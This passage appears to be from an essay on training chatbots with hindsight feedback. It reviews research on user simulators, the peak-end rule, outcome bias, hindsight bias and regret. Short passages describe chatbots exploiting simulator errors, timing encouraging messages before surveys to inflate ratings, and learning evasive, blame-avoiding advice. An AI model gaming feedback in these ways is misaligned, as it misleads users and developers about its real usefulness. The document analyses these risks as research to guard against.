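A model trained with a simulator also tends to learn to exploit the simulator's errors. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained an AI agent with a simulated user whose replies varied little. The agent's reward kept rising, but its performance with a different simulator rose and then fell, because it had adapted to the quirks of the first one. A simulator with more varied replies reduced the problem. RLHS prevents a chatbot from gaining reward by inflating the user's forecast, but the chatbot can still gain reward by exploiting the simulator's errors. A developer could check for this by testing the chatbot with a second simulator or, better, with people.

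Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same, including the models that scored the conversations. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user. Another was trained on messages real people had sent to chatbots. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the first simulator to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the second simulator to the untrained one 58% of the time.

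Larger simulators worked better if they had learned from real messages, but larger role-playing models gave no clear improvement. On a benchmark of real users' requests, an assistant that had practised with a 7B or 14B simulator trained on real messages beat its untrained version 68% of the time, and practising with a 32B one raised this to 75%. The differences between simulators were largest in open-ended tasks such as creative writing. The researchers found none in mathematics or programming, where answers are usually right or wrong. Personal advice is surely closer to creative writing in this respect.

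Suh and colleagues' scoring models rated how well the assistant had served the user's goal, but they weren't given simulated consequences, so the study didn't test RLHS. It still suggests that developers should train hindsight simulators on real verdicts too. That would still require follow-up surveys, but fewer than if every training label came from one.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a related method that uses a user's follow-up message as hindsight. Given that message, such as a complaint that the model ignored an instruction, the model works out how it would have answered had it seen the message first. Training then moves its original answers in that direction. These reactions come from real users and need no survey, but most come within the same conversation, before the user has acted on the answer.

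None of these studies compared a simulated verdict with the one the same person gave after living with the consequences. Data like that from the UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues would make the comparison easy. A simulator would read each conversation and predict whether the person later said that following the advice had made them feel better. If its predictions were no more accurate than a guess based on the person's immediate rating, a developer would have little reason to train on them.

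## Do people remember the experience they had?

Someone who has spent a year in a new job can judge it from memory, whereas a simulator can only predict how she will feel about it. She remembers some of her 230 working days, forgets most of them and forms an overall impression. Psychologists have found that such impressions differ from how people felt at the time in fairly predictable ways.

### The experience and the memory of it

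Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish how an experience feels from how a person later evaluates it. In this section, experienced utility means the sum of how a person felt at each moment, and remembered utility means their overall evaluation afterwards. The paper imagines a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He never remembers the shock, so he has no preference between them. If the manufacturer surveyed him the next day, he would presumably rate them equally.

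If u₁ is how someone feels in the first minute of an experience, u₂ in the second and so on up to minute T, then

Experienced utility = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin assume that adding a neutral period to an experience doesn't change its value, that making a moment more pleasant never makes the whole worse, and that improving one part improves the whole regardless of what came before or after. It follows that if one measures feelings on a suitable scale, the value of an experience depends only on their sum, not their order.

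Remembered utility seems to follow a different formula. In several experiments, researchers could predict people's later evaluations fairly well from just the most intense moment and the last one:

Remembered utility ≈ (u_peak + u_end) / 2.

This is the peak-end rule. The formula doesn't include T, because the length of an experience has little or no effect of its own on how people remember it, which psychologists call duration neglect. Suppose a patient reports her pain every minute, on a scale from 0 to 10, during two procedures:

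| | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in each minute | 3, 5, 7, 8 | 3, 5, 7, 8, 5, 2 |
| Total pain | 23 | 30 |
| Average of worst and last minutes | 8 | 5 |
| Average of all minutes | 5.75 | 5 |

B contains all the pain of A plus two more painful minutes, but the peak-end rule predicts that she will remember B as much less painful than A.

### Cold water and colonoscopies

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested whether people would choose the longer of two such experiences. Thirty-two male students held one hand in moderately painful 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the researchers warmed it by about one degree. When the students chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, including 17 of the 21 whose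 discomfort fell clearly during the extra 30 seconds. In a replication without continuous reports of discomfort, 24 of 37 students chose the longer trial.

On average, the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little to do with their choice. One muttered that it didn't "seem to make much sense". According to Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, people who compare descriptions of a short and a long trial almost always pick the short one. The students seem instead to have compared two memories and picked the one they disliked less.

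Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found a similar pattern among colonoscopy patients, who reported their pain every minute and later rated the total. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but their length had a correlation of only 0.03 with the later ratings. The average of the peak pain and the pain at the end had a correlation of 0.67. The doctors' opinions on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated to how long the procedure had taken. A developer therefore can't count on an outside evaluator to correct the user's mistake.

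In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tried to use duration neglect to improve patients' memories. They randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients given the prolonged ending reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 compared with 2.5 out of 10). Afterwards they also rated the total discomfort lower, at 4.4 compared with 4.9, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. The prolonged group also happened to report slightly less pain earlier in the procedure, so the ending may not explain the whole difference.

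Over about the next five years, 53% of the patients with the prolonged ending and 48% of the others came back for another colonoscopy. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings.

### How much do the peak and the end matter?

In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 estimates and found an average correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end measure and later evaluations. Duration had essentially no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and the end did. In the colonoscopy trial, average pain correlated at 0.56 with remembered discomfort, compared with 0.44 for the worst moment and 0.33 for the last three minutes.

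Procedure B in the table also has the lower average, so a patient who remembered her average pain perfectly, and judged by it, would still prefer B. The students in the cold-water study could likewise have judged by something like an average instead of a sum, without giving special weight to the peak or the end. Duration neglect therefore seems better established than the peak-end rule.

The peak and the end also seem to matter less in everyday life. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,889 people in Germany and Poland for four weeks and collected 131,575 reports of how happy they felt at random moments. Participants then rated the statement "In general, I feel happy". A person's average report explained 45.7% of the variation in these ratings. Adding the happiest moment and the last one raised this to 48.1%.

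The wording of the question affected people's answers. When the researchers asked some participants to estimate their average response over the four weeks, the single happiest moment and the last moment had no detectable effect on the estimate, but the happiest day or week still did. People also remembered more happiness and much more anxiety than they had reported at the time. They overestimated their anxiety by 1.2 standard deviations when asked about the past four weeks, but by only 0.67 when asked for their average response.

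Duration neglect may also have limits. In a conference poster, Li and Lapate report a peak-end effect without duration neglect for sequences that mixed different emotions. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin acknowledge that the experiments they review used short episodes in which people were passive, and that none of the episodes mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. A year in a job is long, active and mixed, so the cold-water result may not apply to it.

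### Remembering feelings in the light of later opinions

In July 1992 Ross Perot, an independent candidate for US president, abruptly withdrew from the race. Levine (1997), in *Reconstructing memory for emotions*, asked 227 Perot supporters how they felt about it. Perot later re-entered the race, and after the November election 147 of them recalled their feelings from July. Those who now thought well of him overestimated how hopeful they had been and underestimated how angry they had been. Those who had turned against him underestimated their hope but remembered their anger in full. Levine concluded that people partly infer their past feelings from what they think now.

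The woman may therefore remember her first weeks as less miserable than they were if she has come to like her boss by December, or as more miserable if she has just missed a promotion. She may also misremember what she had expected, which is a form of hindsight bias.

Remembering facts well doesn't seem to help people remember their feelings. In *Remembering Facts versus Feelings in the Wake of Political Events*, Levine, Murphy and colleagues (2021) studied 571 people after the 2016 US presidential election and 733 after Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion. Participants rated their feelings within days and recalled them six months later. On average, they overestimated their anger and underestimated their happiness and fear. After the researchers accounted for how important the event was to participants, those who remembered the facts best were no better at remembering their feelings. The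 American sample included 33 people with exceptional autobiographical memory, who can often describe particular days from decades ago. They remembered the facts of the election better than other people did, but were no better at remembering their feelings.

Showing the woman her old conversation with the chatbot would remind her what it had said, but probably not how she felt in her first week at work. To learn how she felt, a developer has to ask her during that week.

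### Remembering the chosen option too favourably

People also misremember the options they had. In *Misremembrance of Options Past* (Mather, Shafir and Johnson, 2000), participants chose between options such as two job candidates. Later they saw a list of features and said which candidate, if either, had each one. They attributed more of the good features to the candidate they had chosen, both correctly and incorrectly, and sometimes more of the bad features to the one they had rejected.

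In *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather (2007) told some participants that they had chosen an option they had actually rejected. These participants then remembered that option more favourably, so initial liking alone doesn't explain why people remember more good features of what they chose. This distortion of memory can occur even if choosing something doesn't also make people want it more.

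Mather and colleagues suggest that remembering choices this way may protect people from regret but make it harder for them to learn from experience. It would also make it harder for a developer to learn from their ratings. The woman might remember that the new company offered flexible hours when in fact her old one did, and so regret the move less than if she remembered both offers correctly. Comparing her with users who ignored the advice and stayed wouldn't necessarily solve this, because they may overrate their choice too. But this distortion is easier to correct than a false memory of a feeling, because if she pasted both offers into the original conversation, the survey can show them to her again.

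### Should the memory count anyway?

Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003), in *What to Do on Spring Break?*, argue that remembered experience matters because it guides what people do next. They gave 41 students handheld computers that asked seven times a day how much they were enjoying their holiday. Four weeks later the students rated how much they had enjoyed it, and a week after that they said whether they would take the same holiday again, knowing what they now knew. Remembered enjoyment predicted their answers. Enjoyment reported during the holiday didn't improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for remembered enjoyment.

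The last question is effectively a hindsight label, which suggests that these labels depend on memory even when it conflicts with the experience. But the study was small, and it measured whether people wanted to go again, not whether they went. Predicting what people will choose also doesn't establish what is good for them. Wirtz and colleagues conclude that people probably often make choices that don't maximise their enjoyment.

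A better argument for memory is that people may reasonably care about the shape of an experience. The sum gives a year that starts badly and steadily improves the same value as that year in reverse. The woman might prefer the improving year even if she saw both laid out month by month, because the early difficulties would have led somewhere. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, sees philosophical problems with two principles behind the sum: that each period can be valued separately, and that its timing doesn't matter. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin don't claim that only pleasure and pain matter. They apply their theory only where someone has already decided that experienced utility is a relevant standard.

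Memories are also experiences. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin count the slide shows and storytelling after a safari as part of the safari's outcome. Similarly, a mildly unpleasant extra minute could be well worth it if it brings a patient back for cancer screening.

The choice of the longer cold-water trial is harder to defend. The students had tried both trials, so by John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges their preference should carry a lot of weight. But people reject the longer trial when they see the two side by side. Kahneman and colleagues point out that doctors would face a dilemma, because few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, yet patients who had experienced both versions would generally prefer to repeat the longer one. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, examines whether a doctor should prolong the pain in such a case.

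On reflection, a person might therefore give extra weight to how the year ended, but she probably wouldn't ignore how many months she was miserable.

### What a system could learn from remembered satisfaction

Suppose a company trains a customer-service chatbot on ratings that customers give the next day. Getting a refund takes 40 minutes, and customers' irritation stays at 6 out of 10 throughout. The chatbot could halve the time, or it could finish with a warm apology and a small voucher that reduce irritation in the last minute to 2.

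| | Total irritation | Average of peak and end | Average of all minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 240 | 6 | 6 |
| Half the time | 120 | 6 | 6 |
| Better ending | 236 | 4 | 5.9 |

If customers follow the peak-end rule, the chatbot learns to end conversations with apologies and vouchers. If they instead remember their average irritation, those endings improve its feedback very little. But even if they remembered the average perfectly, their feedback still wouldn't reward the chatbot for saving them twenty minutes.

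Better endings are good in themselves, and a chatbot should probably apologise after a bad 40 minutes. But better endings become a problem when they replace more valuable improvements, or when the system times them to influence the survey. A career chatbot that knew the survey date could send an encouraging message the evening before. The results from everyday life suggest that this would only slightly change how someone rates a whole year, but a system under training can exploit even a small effect if producing it takes almost no effort. Choosing the survey date at random and hiding it from the system would prevent it from timing messages this way.

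### What would better measurements cost?

Momentary sampling, also called experience sampling, avoids most of the problem by asking people how they feel at random times during the day, but it is demanding. Scharbert and colleagues contacted participants four or five times a day for four weeks, and people in their largest sample answered 66 times on average. If each answer took 30 seconds, that is more than half an hour per person. Depending on the sample, the researchers offered course credit, payments of €30 or more, or a chance to win part of €10,000. The method also has a limit, since the woman's mood at a given moment doesn't show whether she was right to change jobs.

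With the day reconstruction method, people divide the previous day into episodes, note how long each one lasted and rate how they felt during it. This avoids interrupting them, and the developer can weight each feeling by its duration. But it takes much longer than answering a single question and still relies on memory, if only of the day before. In the study of regretted phone use, people similarly reviewed their day in the evening, with screenshots to help them remember. That raises a privacy problem, since few users would want a company to take a screenshot every five seconds.

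Asking people to rate their day once, at the end, takes less effort than asking for reports throughout the day. In *How was your day?*, Neubauer and colleagues (2020) found that end-of-day ratings agreed fairly well with the average of reports made during the day, though ratings of negative feelings were biased slightly towards the worst and most recent moments.

For short interactions, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin suggest a simpler method of asking separately how long an experience lasted and how it felt on average. A chatbot company already records the length, so it only needs to ask about the average and multiply the two. The refund that takes half as long would then count as half as irritating.

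A developer could also combine the methods by paying a few hundred volunteers to do both the momentary sampling and the later survey. It could then estimate how far their remembered ratings differ from the average of their momentary reports, and use the result to correct everyone else's ratings. This would work only if people who agree to five interruptions a day remember their experiences in much the same way as people who don't.

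## Does knowing the outcome distort the verdict on the advice?

Even if the woman remembers the chatbot's advice and her year at work perfectly, she may judge the advice unfairly. If the new company collapses in March because its founder hid its debts, she will probably think worse of the chatbot for recommending the job, although nobody outside the company could have known. This is outcome bias, which means judging a decision better or worse because of how it turned out, when the result was not knowable at the time.

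### How often does luck favour the worse adviser?

Suppose two chatbots give career advice. Following A's advice works out 80% of the time, and following B's works out 60% of the time. One person follows each, and both judge the advice only by how things went. B gets the better verdict if A's follower is unlucky and B's is lucky, which has a probability of

0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

A gets the better verdict 32% of the time, and the other 56% are ties. So when the two verdicts differ, they favour the worse adviser more than a quarter of the time. With more followers, the developer can compare success rates:

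| Followers of each chatbot | B looks better | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 56% |
| 10 | 11% | 12% |
| 50 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Ten followers are enough to remove most ties, but it takes dozens to make a wrong ranking unlikely. A large developer has far more followers than that, and a reward model in effect averages over many similar conversations.

That average can still be wrong, however many labels the developer collects. One problem is rare disasters. Suppose a chatbot's investment advice ruins one in 1,000 of the people who follow it. A sample of 500 of them has a 61% chance of including nobody who was ruined. Even in a sample of a million, each ruined person can only lower a five-star rating to one star, so the average falls by at most 0.004 stars, which a slightly friendlier tone could offset.

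One chatbot may also get harder cases than the other. Suppose A succeeds in 90% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, and B in 80% and 40%. If nine tenths of A's users have hard cases and nine tenths of B's have easy ones, A succeeds 72% of the time and B 76%, although A does better on both easy and hard cases.

Finally, people may overreact to bad results. Suppose bold advice leaves 80% of people ten points better off and 20% ten points worse off, an average gain of six, while cautious advice leaves everyone four points better off. If the unlucky people rate the bold advice as though they had lost 30 points, its average falls to two, below the cautious advice. Their rating is a mistake only if they wouldn't give the loss that much weight on reflection.

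### Surgeons and roulette wheels

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man of 55 had chest pain that had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, even though they had been told to rate the quality of the thinking. Over seven such pairs of cases, the average difference was 0.70 points.

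The researchers questioned eight students afterwards, and seven said outcomes shouldn't count. Four thought they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher.

Baron and Hershey also used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, to rule out the possibility that the students suspected the doctor knew something they didn't. In one gamble, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated him 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Across all the gambles, winning instead of losing raised the rating by about ten points, and learning that the rejected option would have done worse instead of better raised it by about five.

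In another experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate had twice chosen a deck of cards for them, with $20 at stake each time. They then said whether they would let the classmate choose again. After two wins, 18 became more willing and one became less willing. After two losses, five became more willing and 20 became less willing. If a developer asks users "Would you follow this chatbot's advice again?", their answers are likely to depend on how the advice turned out in a similar way.

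In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. When the doctor decided, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient decided, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. The effect was larger than in the original 1988 study, perhaps because the students in that study judged both versions and often repeated their earlier rating.

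*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a set of survey answers from over 2,000 people, includes a version of the case in which the operation that succeeded had an 8% risk of death and the one that killed the patient had only a 2% risk. The decision that ended badly was therefore the better one, but people still rated it lower, at 0.88 compared with 1.66.

Only 44 of Aiyer and colleagues' participants said outcomes shouldn't count, and they showed outcome bias too, at 0.64 standard deviations. Most of the others thought outcomes should count, so one could argue that outcome bias belongs in a person's reflective preference. But many of Baron and Hershey's participants admitted they had been biased and said they hadn't thought about the role of outcomes until the researchers asked. Some people would probably withdraw their verdict if they considered carefully whether outcomes should count.

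### "I knew it all along"

Hindsight bias is a mistake about probability. Baron and Hershey describe an experiment in which Baruch Fischhoff (1975) told people how a story ended and asked how likely that ending would have seemed to someone who didn't know it. Their estimates were higher than those of people who really didn't know the ending. Chen and colleagues replicated the effect in 2021. The size of the effect differs between general-knowledge questions, real events and case histories, according to a 1991 meta-analysis by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, cited in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024).

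A woman with hindsight bias thinks the chatbot should have predicted the bankruptcy. If she instead accepts that the risk looked like 2%, she may still rate the advice lower because the bankruptcy happened, which is outcome bias. The two biases can add up, but they need different remedies. Showing her the chatbot's original estimate may help with hindsight bias. It probably won't eliminate outcome bias, since Baron and Hershey's participants still showed it with the exact odds in front of them.

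### When is the outcome fair evidence?

Judging by results is often sensible. Suppose the woman doesn't know whether she consulted A or B and considers them equally likely. If the advice works out, the probability that it came from A rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 33%, so she should think somewhat less of her adviser.

Baron and Hershey accept this argument when the adviser knew things that the evaluator doesn't. A bad result then suggests that the adviser overlooked something or ignored a warning. They also accept that people can learn the odds from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions, just as they can estimate the share of red cards in an unfamiliar deck by drawing from it. Neither defence applies if the evaluator already knows the odds and everything the adviser knew, as with the roulette wheel.

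With chatbots, the evaluator usually knows only part of this. The conversation shows what the woman told the chatbot and how it replied, but not whether it took "the commute takes about half an hour" from a timetable or guessed. If the journey takes 70 minutes, she has learned that the chatbot made an error, and she is right to lower her rating. Similarly, the shoppers in the RLHS study were mostly right to mark down the chatbot that had misled them. The discovery of the founder's hidden debts, however, doesn't reveal an error of this kind.

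*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decisions, makes the stricter argument that scoring choices by their outcomes "measures the wrong thing", because the outcome depends on uncertainty the decision maker can't control. Such scoring is defensible only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. This argument is persuasive for a single decision. But a developer who trains on thousands of similar cases is trying to learn those probabilities, and has less reason to worry about luck than about errors that averaging doesn't remove.

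### Do people judge AI advice in the same way?

There is little direct evidence on whether knowing the outcome distorts people's ratings of a chatbot's advice. To test this, researchers would give people the same advice, randomly vary how it turned out and ask them to rate it, but recent studies have mostly tested something slightly different.

In *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), participants entrusted a risky investment to an agent, who could make the decision or leave it to an algorithm. The participants then rewarded or penalised the agent, before or after learning the result. Outcome bias was significant whether the agent or the algorithm had made the choice.

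In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025), researchers showed 900 people identical sequences of successes and failures, attributing them to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher success rate changed people's beliefs most when they thought the forecaster was human, so people may read somewhat less into an AI's lucky streak. They may also be more lenient towards someone who relied on a machine. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), people who had delegated a task that went wrong were judged more favourably if they had delegated it to a machine rather than a person.

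In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 people to imagine buying airline tickets, a winter jacket or shares and being disappointed. Overall, regret didn't depend on whether the advice came from an AI or an expert. People were much less willing to use an adviser again after following advice that proved wrong than after rejecting advice that proved right. That is partly reasonable, since wrong advice is some evidence of a bad adviser. All the outcomes were bad, so the study can't show how much a good outcome would have helped.

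### Do AI judges have the same biases?

Language models used as judges, as in RLHS, have well-documented biases, but researchers have rarely tested them for outcome bias. One standard set of tests, described in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), covers twelve biases, including a preference for longer answers and deference to authority, but not outcome bias or hindsight bias.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested language models for hindsight bias. Jhang gave them 90 everyday situations, each with two possible consequences, and asked how likely each consequence was. In separate calls, Jhang told the models that one of the consequences had happened and instructed them to disregard this. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash then rated that consequence slightly less likely than they had without knowing the outcome,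 which is the opposite of hindsight bias. Without the instruction, Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.93 percentage points higher than with it.

Perhaps the models recognise the test and overcorrect, but Jhang doesn't identify a cause. Other tasks may give different results. Jhang cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who found that models comparing clinical timelines did shift in the direction of hindsight bias. A model that estimates probabilities well could still rate advice lower when it ended badly.

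Irrelevant information can sway an AI judge. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge checked whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. When the prompt included a false warning from an earlier check, the judge still failed the agent, and the score fell from 0.99 to 0.70. News of a bad outcome might have a similar effect, especially when the advice being judged is harder to check than a database.

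### Hiding the outcome

The most direct remedy is to have someone rate the advice without knowing what happened. *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI personal assistants, does roughly this. Two language models review the record of an assistant's actions with the final outcome labels removed, and the software adds the outcomes only after the reviews are final. However, the record still includes the assistant's messages, which may describe the results.

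Removing the outcome from an AI judge's prompt is better than asking the judge to ignore it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are very poor at estimating what they would have decided without a piece of information. Calling the model again without that information shows what it would have decided. People can't forget an outcome on request, so a blind human rating has to come from someone who hasn't seen it.

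Hiding the outcome also removes much of what makes hindsight useful. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), a language model gave its highest ranking to the adviser with the worst simulated outcomes, because that adviser was fluent and confident. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, passed 92.3% of the task attempts that a benchmark's own scoring had failed. A judge who doesn't know the outcome can easily overrate bad advice, just as a user can when rating it on the spot.

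A compromise would be to show the judge whatever the chatbot could have found out at the time, but not what happened later. For the job offer, the judge would see the timetable and the company's published accounts but wouldn't learn about the bankruptcy. Whoever decides what the chatbot could have found out should preferably not know the outcome either, since hindsight bias makes surprises look predictable.

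### Correcting for the outcome

Another remedy is to compare each verdict with the usual verdict in similar cases. In the earlier example, where A got most of the hard cases, the two chatbots together succeeded in 67% of hard cases and 81% of easy ones. At those rates, A would have succeeded in 68.4% of its cases and B in 79.6%. A actually succeeded in 72% and B in 76%, so the comparison correctly ranks A above B. But the developer has to know which cases were hard, and the comparison doesn't remove luck from any single verdict.

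With simulated hindsight, the evaluator could see several possible outcomes. Simulating a year ten times for each piece of advice would reduce the effect of luck as much as observing ten people who followed it, if the simulator gets the probabilities right. Seeing several outcomes might also remind people of arguments they would overlook if they saw only one. Baron and Hershey suspected that a death on the operating table draws attention to the risks of surgery, but this explained at most part of the bias in their experiments.

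An easier option is to remind people of the adviser's reasoning. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study by Sezer and colleagues (2016) in which drawing attention to a decision maker's intentions before the evaluation reduced outcome bias. A survey could show the woman the chatbot's reasons again before asking for her verdict.

It also makes sense to collect ratings before and after the outcome. If her rating falls from five to two, the developer can check whether she learned of an error or just had bad luck. The earlier rating may influence the later one, as it did for the students in 1988. AI judges have a similar problem. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns that an earlier score left in the prompt can sway the next one, so each rating should come from a separate call.

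The later survey could also ask two questions: "Are you glad you took the job?" and "Was the advice good, given what the chatbot could have known?" Some regret scales used in medicine mix the two. Separate questions would let people say that the advice was good even though the job turned out badly. They won't eliminate outcome bias, since Baron and Hershey asked specifically about the quality of the thinking and still found it.

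### Learning to avoid blame

If these biases remain in the labels, a chatbot trained on them may learn to recommend staying put, because people will blame it for bad moves but rarely for missed opportunities. If it tells the woman to take the job and the job is bad, she finds out, but if it tells her to stay, she will probably never learn that the new job would have been wonderful. Participants in the roulette experiment did mark people down for missing a better result, but only because the researchers told them about that result.

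The model could also learn not to recommend anything, because a balanced list of considerations followed by "only you can decide" can't turn out to be wrong. Such an answer is sometimes appropriate, but it may be of little use to someone who wanted help with a difficult decision.

Ismagilova and Ploner's experiment provides some evidence against this worry. The agents knew whether others would judge them before or after the outcome, but they took about as much risk and relied on the algorithm about as often in both cases. However, the agents were people in a short experiment, and a chatbot in training may respond to differences in reward that people would ignore.

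The biases can also encourage risk. If a risky investment pays off for 999 people in 1,000, people judging by results will mostly praise the advice to make it, and on a five-point scale the one person it ruined barely lowers the average. The same chatbot could therefore advise too much caution about changing jobs and too little about rare catastrophes. A developer would have to check for each problem separately, because an average rating could hide both.

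## Does what people regret depend on when they are asked?

One user might take a new job on a chatbot's recommendation and end up worse off. Another might turn down a better job on its recommendation and lose just as much. A fair label would count the two mistakes equally, but people tend to regret one more than the other, and which one may depend on how long ago they made the decision.

### Acting and failing to act

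In 1982 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors. Paul owns shares in company A, considers switching to company B and decides against it. George owns shares in company B and switches to company A. Each then learns that he would be $1,200 better off if he held shares in B. A large majority of participants thought George would feel more regret, although both had lost the same amount and held the same shares.

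Kahneman and Tversky argued that doing nothing is usually the norm, so people can easily imagine George leaving his shares alone. A loss hurts more when it is easy to imagine avoiding it. Psychologists call the result the action effect.

If this explanation is right, the effect should reverse when doing nothing is the strange choice. Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, tested this with a story about two football coaches. One fields three new players and the other keeps his team unchanged, and both lose 3–0. Over three experiments, 78% of students thought the coach who made changes would feel more regret. If both teams had won their previous match, the figure rose to 91%. If both had lost it 4–0, it fell to 31%. In that case, students also held the passive coach more responsible for the second defeat, and differences in responsibility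 accounted for the differences in regret.

But the earlier defeat had to be informative. When amateur teams had lost to professionals, which reveals little about an amateur team's ability, students split almost evenly over which coach would feel more regret.

Regret also depends on the kind of action. Sepehrinia, Nejat and Baniyaghoub (2023), in *Impact of Actor's Initial State of Engagement in a Course of Action*, gave Iranian participants stories about jobs, investments, courses and parties. When the characters already had jobs, participants expected more regret from switching than from staying. The results are unclear for characters without a job. The text reports more regret for accepting an offer than for refusing it, but the negative test statistic would mean the opposite on the scale used.

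So the action effect should be strongest for someone who leaves a tolerable job. Many people who ask a chatbot whether to resign are presumably already in a bad situation, like the coach whose team has just lost 4–0, and they may blame themselves more for staying than for leaving.

### Does the pattern reverse over time?

Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued in 1994 and 1995 that people regret actions more in the short term and failures to act more in the long term. In one study, they asked 32 people at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York, to think of the thing they most regretted doing in the past week and the thing they most regretted not doing, and then to say which they regretted more. They also asked the same questions about each person's whole life.

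Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, repeated this study with 2,600 visitors to a Chicago science museum. Each visitor wrote two regrets on a card, either from the last few days or from their "life to this point", and hung it on one of two pegs to show which regret was worse.

| Who regretted the action more | Recent regrets | Whole life |
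|---|---|---|
| Ithaca, 32 people | 53% | 16% |
| Chicago, 2,600 people | 58% | 51% |

The share fell in both studies, but by 37 percentage points in Ithaca and only about 7 in Chicago. Even when asked about their whole lives, the museum visitors didn't regret inaction more, and their answers were split almost evenly. Richardson and Gilovich suspect that many visitors were children or teenagers, who haven't had long to miss opportunities. That is plausible, but they didn't record ages, and the 32 people in Ithaca are weak grounds for explaining away the larger Chicago sample.

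Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman (2022) repeated four of the 1994 studies online. The thesis version, Yeung's *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction* (2021), reports results from 988 people. Three studies replicated, with effects roughly half the original size. In one of them, the effect sizes imply that roughly 60% of participants expected the action to cause more regret in the short term, compared with about 75% originally. For the long term, a little under 60% picked the failure to act, compared with about 64% originally. The fourth, the Ithaca study, did not replicate, and responses split almost evenly for both periods.

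Yeung suggests that the word "action" may explain the difference. In two of the studies that replicated, it meant making a change, while in the Ithaca study it meant doing anything. Shouting at a colleague, for example, is an action only in the second sense. The first sense is the relevant one for career advice, so the successful replications are somewhat more useful here than the failed one.

All these figures measure how often people pick one kind of regret, not how strongly they feel it. In *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?*, Towers, Williams and colleagues (2016) asked 500 New Zealanders to describe the greatest regret of their lives. The regrets dated back about 22 years on average. Failures to act made up 54% of them, but people felt the regretted actions slightly more intensely. Intensity depended more on whether the decision had broken a personal rule, such as putting family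 first, than on whether it was an action or a failure to act. A developer who counts regretted decisions could therefore rank two kinds of advice differently from one who averages regret scores.

A bigger gap between this research and hindsight labels is that the people in Ithaca and Chicago compared recent regrets with lifetime regrets, rather than judging one decision at two times. The recent regrets may have been about a rude email and the lifetime regrets about a marriage. A developer asks about the same decision again, and people's regret about it could change differently over time.

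*Rush of regret* (2011), by the psychologist Amy Summerville, comes closer because it followed fresh regrets over time. They faded, but less when they concerned a goal the person was still pursuing and could still reach. The differences between regrets about actions and inactions also didn't match those found in studies where people look back, and Summerville concludes that immediate and retrospective regrets may be fundamentally different. So the reversal might partly reflect which regrets people recall, rather than how any one regret changes over time.

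### Why a missed opportunity might hurt for longer

Gilovich and Medvec proposed several reasons for the reversal. First, people do more to repair a mistaken action than a mistaken failure to act. A woman who regrets taking a job because of the commute can move house, ask to work from home or look for another job. Someone who turned the offer down usually can't get it back.

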